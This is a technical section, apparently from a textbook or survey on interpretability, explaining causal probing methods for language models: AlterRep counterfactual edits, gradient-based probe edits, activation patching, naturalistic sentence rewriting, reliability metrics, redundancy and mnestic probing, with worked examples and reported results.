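3. What would a model without the property do?

A probe tests only whether a property can be predicted from a model's representations. To test whether the trained model uses the property, a researcher edits its activations, keeps all its weights fixed and measures how the output changes. Retraining the encoder, as CausaLM does, or refitting a classifier to edited vectors tests whether a model can learn to do the task without the property, because training can find substitutes for what the edit removed.

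Suppose a classifier recognises nurses' biographies with 90% accuracy, using pronouns and words such as "ward". Removing the pronoun information might lower its accuracy to 70%, but a classifier refitted to the edited vectors could rely more on "ward" and reach 88%. The 20-point drop measures how much the original classifier depended on pronouns. A developer who wanted a fairer classifier would lose only two points of accuracy by using the refitted one.

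Amnesic probing removes the property from a frozen model's representations, while a *counterfactual intervention* gives the property another value. After "The keys to the cabinet", removing number should make "is" and "are" about equally likely, whereas changing plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". General damage to the vector can also even out the two probabilities, but it is less likely to favor one particular wrong word. Changing the value is therefore a stricter test of whether the model uses number.

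| Method | Are weights retrained? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | No, and nothing is edited | Whether a classifier can read the property |
| Amnesic probing | No | Whether the output gets worse without the property |
| Counterfactual intervention | No | Whether the output follows the property's value |
| CausaLM, refitted classifier | Yes | What a model without the property would do |

### AlterRep: moving a vector across INLP's boundaries

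Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a method for changing a property's value. INLP supplies several classifier directions $w_i$ at right angles to each other, here scaled to length 1. Let $h_{\text{null}}$ be what remains of a vector after INLP has removed them all. AlterRep adds the directions back with the signs it wants:

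$$h^{+} = h_{\text{null}} + \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h^{-} = h_{\text{null}} - \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the score of classifier $i$ on $h^{-}$ is $-\alpha\,|w_i \cdot h|$. All of INLP's classifiers therefore assign $h^{-}$ to the negative class and $h^{+}$ to the positive one. With $\alpha = 1$, a vector that has to change sides moves to its mirror image, and a larger $\alpha$ moves it further.

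In the earlier two-coordinate example, INLP's first direction was $(2, -1)$. A plural noun at $(3, 2)$ has the part $(1.6, -0.8)$ along that direction, and INLP's first round subtracts this part, leaving $(1.4, 2.8)$. To make the noun singular, AlterRep subtracts the same part again, which gives $(-0.2, 3.6)$. With $\alpha = 4$, it subtracts four times the part from $(1.4, 2.8)$, which gives $(-5, 6)$.

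Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where BERT has to fill the gap with "is" or "are". The verb comes after the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". A model that wrongly placed the verb inside the clause would make it agree with "officers". The experiment went like this:

1. Run INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All verbs in these training sentences were in the past tense, so that the directions wouldn't pick up the number of the verb.
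2. At one layer, edit the vector in the gap so that it encodes "inside" or "outside", with $\alpha = 4$.
3. Run the remaining layers and compute the probability of error, which is the wrong verb's share of the total probability of "is" and "are".

In BERT-base, the error was about 8% before any edit. Encoding "inside" at the middle layers raised it by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding "outside", which was already correct, lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. The error had little room to fall, so Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at the sentences BERT had originally got wrong. On those sentences, encoding "outside" lowered the error by up to 16 points.

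The contrast between the two edits is good evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries, because damage alone would tend to push the error towards 50% whichever value the edit encoded. The 16-point drop is weaker evidence by itself, because damage would also lower an error that started above 50%. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and ten sets of random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well.

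Probes could detect clause boundaries with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the input vectors, but the edits had the expected effect only at the middle layers. The size of the push also needs checking, because with $\alpha = 8$ the error rose somewhat even on sentences that the edit should not have affected.

### Following a probe's gradient

AlterRep needs linear classifiers. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used a nonlinear probe instead. They kept the probe's weights fixed and changed the vector by gradient descent until the probe predicted the desired value:

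$$h \leftarrow h - \mu\, \frac{\partial L(f(h),\, z')}{\partial h}$$

Here $f$ is the probe, $z'$ the desired value, $L$ the probe's loss and $\mu$ the size of each step.

The test sentences had two valid readings. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" takes "was" if only the dog was falling, and "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog falling. The probe predicted how far apart words were in the sentence's syntactic tree. In a large BERT model, moving the vectors towards the plural reading significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at layers including 6 to 14. Another probe accurately predicted each word's depth in the tree but produced no consistent effect.

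Gradient edits resemble adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. An edit can therefore change the probe's prediction without changing the information the model uses. This is less likely to have happened if the model's output also changes in the way the rules of grammar require. If the output stays the same, either the edit failed or the model doesn't use the property, and the experiment can't show which.

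*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's output scores instead of a probe. To change singular to plural, the method moves the vector in the direction that most increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the output weights for the two words. On Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M, the method changed the target property and preserved others better than earlier methods did. But because the edit is chosen to change the verb, the changed verb can't show that the model relies on number. The method is therefore more useful for controlling output than for explaining which properties the model relies on.

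### Swapping activations between paired sentences

Another way to change a value is *activation patching*, which copies the value from a second sentence. A researcher runs the model on "The key ___" and "The keys ___", then repeats the first run with one of its activations replaced by the corresponding activation from the second. If the model now prefers "are", the copied activation contains something that affects the choice of verb. The two sentences should differ only in the property, since the copy also transfers every other difference.

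A more precise version swaps only part of the vector. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write it as

$$\hat{h} = A^{-1}\big((I - D)\,A\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,A\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The matrix $A$ changes the coordinates, and $D$ selects the new coordinates that should encode the property. The edit takes the selected coordinates from the source sentence and the rest from the target sentence. A method called *distributed alignment search* trains $A$ so that these swaps produce the expected outputs, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because $A$ is trained to make the swaps succeed, they need testing on sentence pairs not used in training.

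### Changing the sentence itself

A researcher can also rewrite the text and run the model on the new version. The resulting representations are guaranteed to be natural if the new sentence is natural. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues did this in Spanish in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022). Their program changes the gender or number of a noun and then corrects the words that must agree with it, turning "el programador talentoso" (the talented male programmer) into "la programadora talentosa" (the talented female programmer). It works on ordinary text rather than templates, but a native speaker judged only 73 of 100 results to be correct.

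With such pairs, the average effect of gender on a representation is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^{\text{masc}} - h_i^{\text{fem}}\right)$$

Amini and colleagues compared this with the difference between the average vectors of masculine and feminine nouns in the original text, which is the direction mean projection deletes. In multilingual BERT, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.96 for number but only 0.80 for gender. The rest of the sentence is the same within each pair, but the masculine and feminine groups also differ in what people write about men and women. The gender direction that mean projection deletes therefore probably includes some of that context.

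Testing on the pairs also changes how well a classifier appears to read the property. Probes predicted a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 60% when the test set also contained the rewritten sentences, so the probes had relied heavily on context.

Adding $\psi$ to a vector or subtracting it approximates the effect of rewriting the sentence. For masked nouns, this closed more than half the gap between RoBERTa's original predictions and its predictions for the rewritten sentence.

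Replacing a value in the text can work better than deleting it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of whether language models explain their answers faithfully, points out that a model can still infer a person's race from their name after the race is deleted from a question. If the question states a different race, the model may use that one instead. But replacement isn't always possible. Most Spanish nouns for things have a fixed gender, so Amini and colleagues changed gender only for people and animals.

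### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues compared removal with changing the value in BERT. They judged each edit with validation probes, trained on original vectors. Let $P$ be a probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit and $P^*$ the probabilities it should give. The distance $\delta$ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a property with $k$ values, *completeness* is

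$$C_{\text{change}} = 1 - \delta(P, P^*), \qquad C_{\text{removal}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(P, P^*)$$

$P^*$ assigns a probability of 1 to the new value when an edit changes the property's value, and equal probability to every value when an edit removes the property. Suppose a probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.8 after an edit. If the edit was meant to make the noun plural, completeness is 0.8. If it was meant to remove number, the probability is 0.3 away from the target of 0.5, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$.

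*Selectivity* measures how little the probe's probabilities for another property change:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest change possible. If a probe for the other property moves from 90% to 60%, $m$ is 0.9 and selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.9 = 0.67$. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, and the harmonic mean gives it a low score.

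The experiment used Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the number of the subject, "boy". The property to preserve was the number of "keys", the other noun before the verb. Canby and colleagues edited the vector in the gap. For the last layer, each method's most reliable setting gave these scores:

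| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient change | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient change | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM takes one step along the gradient of a nonlinear probe, PGD takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. These three methods were the most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods were the least reliable at nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers, where the gradient edits were more reliable.

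They also found that more reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before any edit, and AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero at most settings. But this comparison favours changing the value, because a perfect change would make BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, while after a perfect removal it would still be right about half the time.

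### Does removal produce vectors the model never meets?

In these experiments, INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers but differed greatly in completeness. Canby and colleagues therefore suspect that removal itself is the problem. They argue that changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, but no English sentence contains a noun without number. A vector without number would then be unlike anything the probes or the model processed in training.

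Some ordinary sentences don't determine the property's value. In "The sheep by the gate ___ white", the blank can be "is" or "are", and the model can't tell from the sentence whether "sheep" is singular or plural. Removal aims for similar uncertainty, so the vectors a model produces from ordinary text can come close to it.

The two-coordinate example also shows that changing a property's value can produce a less natural vector than removing the property does. LEACE moves the plural noun from $(3, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$, a point where singular and plural nouns are equally likely and both occur fairly often. AlterRep with $\alpha = 4$ moves it to $(-5, 6)$, where a natural singular noun would appear only if one of its noise terms were ten standard deviations from its mean.

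BERT's vectors probably overlap less than the ones in the example. Canby and colleagues' probe identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy, so few natural vectors can lie between the two groups. Deleting many directions at once can also leave a combination of values that never occurs in real text. So the concern is reasonable, but the low completeness scores are weak evidence for it, because several features of the test could have lowered them:

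- **The probes were not retrained on edited vectors.** If a probe gave every edited vector a 90% chance of being singular, its answers would contain no information about number, but completeness would be only 0.2. Retrained probes would show whether number had survived.
- **The labels were unbalanced.** About 70% of the subjects in the test set were singular. A probe that fell back on this frequency after a perfect removal would score 0.6.
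- **The probes were nonlinear,** while INLP and RLACE only try to stop linear classifiers. With linear validation probes, the removal methods had higher completeness but lower selectivity.
- **The target for removal is harder to hit.** A change succeeds anywhere far enough past the probe's boundary, but removal has to land where the probe gives exactly 50%. If the probe's answer changes abruptly near the boundary, a small leftover difference makes it confident again.

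AlterRep's best setting in the table, $\alpha = 0.1$, suggests that the last of these matters. If the directions have length 1, this setting keeps only a tenth of the part that INLP deletes. The result would be very close to a vector with number removed, and about as unnatural, yet the probe gave the intended value with near certainty. (The formula Canby and colleagues print leaves the scale of the directions unclear, so the two edits may have been less similar than this.)

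They also did not test LEACE or mean projection, which did better than INLP in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' controls for amnesic probing. The results for INLP and RLACE may therefore not apply to these two methods.

Changing the value can also produce unnatural vectors, even when it copies real activations. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around $(0, 0)$. Copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. In real models, they found that swaps from alignment search, shifts along the difference between two averages, and reconstruction from learned features all produced vectors that diverged from the natural distribution.

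Moving a vector away from natural ones is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is more serious if the edited vector activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text, because the model can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in models and tried to detect when an edit had used them. Measuring the edited vector's distance from natural ones did not work, and on a gender task it did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Checking whether units in later layers left their usual range worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of that range.

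In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on such unusual activity, but in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of the successful swaps for verb agreement did. Researchers therefore need to check the mechanism behind a successful change in each model.

Canby and colleagues' results support changing the value when the property has an obvious alternative and grammar predicts how the output should change. Removal is more convenient when there are many possible values. With 41 grammatical relations, for example, a word's relation could be changed to any of 40 others, whereas removing it takes a single edit. Removal also doesn't need paired sentences, but this is an advantage only over swaps, since AlterRep and gradient edits can work from the same labels as removal.

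### Redundancy and null results

A model may hold the same information in several places. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vector that contains two identical copies of a sentence's structure. If the probe reads the second copy and the model's later layers read the first, an edit guided by the probe changes only the second. The output stays the same even though the model uses sentence structure.

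They tested for redundancy by splitting BERT's 768-number vectors in half and estimating how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the syntactic tree. In a BERT model trained to answer questions, the first half contained an estimated 2.7 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.8 and the whole vector 2.8, so either half contained almost all the information about depth that the whole vector did.

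To address this, they switched off a random part of the vector at each step of the probe's training. The resulting *dropout probe* has to learn to use every copy of the information, so editing the vector along its gradient changes every copy. In 2021, Tucker, Qian and Levy had found that editing syntax had only small and inconsistent effects in a BERT model that answers questions, and suggested that the model might not use syntax. But with dropout probes, a similar model changed its answers to questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" as expected from the edited syntax. Dropout probes were slightly worse at reading syntax than ordinary ones, so better accuracy can't explain the larger effects.

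Tucker and colleagues also improved the model's answers by giving it the correct reading of sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green", where it had to work out what was green. This improvement is hard to attribute to damage.

Their edits had no effect on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both models answered yes for every sentence in the main test even without the edits, so this task is a poor test of what information they use.

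LEACE and repeated projection can both remove two copies of a property from the same vector if both copies are linear. Copies that are nonlinear or at another word's position can survive, so an unchanged output alone never shows that the model doesn't use the property.

### Keeping only the property: mnestic probing

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, found a null result that had to be wrong. Their task was to judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun phrase replaced by another. "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but "I didn't eat an apple" does not imply "I didn't eat fruit". The answer depends on exactly two features: the relation between the phrases, for example whether the second is more general, and the direction of the context, which words such as "not" can reverse.

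They used INLP to remove each feature, then both together, and finally the correct answer itself, from the vector that the model's final classifier reads. For a RoBERTa model with 79.8% accuracy on the task, the results were:

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 points |
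| Direction of the context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 points |
| Both features together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 points |
| The correct answer | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 points |

In the last row, the model still gave the answer about 78% of the time after removal, so the information must have survived. The row therefore can't mean that the model doesn't need the answer. In another RoBERTa model, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, but most of that model's results showed as little change as the last row.

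Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the vectors are highly redundant and that INLP removed too few of their many dimensions. They also say the final classifier is linear and so can't use information that remains encoded nonlinearly. But if it were linear, a new linear probe with the same weights would match its accuracy. Either the probes were poorly trained, or the final classifier isn't linear. The usual RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer, which could explain how it recovered the answer.

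Their alternative, *mnestic probing*, does the reverse of amnesic probing. It keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes all the others. If $P$ is INLP's projection, amnesic probing passes $Ph$ to the rest of the model and mnestic probing passes

$$(I - P)\,h$$

This gave results closer to what the task requires. Task accuracy rose quickly as Rozanova and colleagues kept more of the directions for the correct answer, or for both features together. Keeping the directions for the relation between phrases worked nearly as well. Keeping those for the direction of the context did not clearly work better than keeping random directions, so the test did not show that the classifier uses this feature, although the task requires it.

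Mnestic probing keeps only a chosen set of directions and tests whether they are enough for the task, while amnesic probing removes them and tests whether the model needs them. If the model has two copies of the same information, each copy might be enough without being necessary. The kept directions can also contain correlated information, and deleting nearly everything else makes the vector very unusual.

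Comparing against random directions is especially important here, because accuracy rises as more of the vector is restored. The comparison needs more than one random set, because Rozanova and colleagues found that accuracy with as few as three random directions could match that of the full vector or fall far below it, depending on which three they kept.
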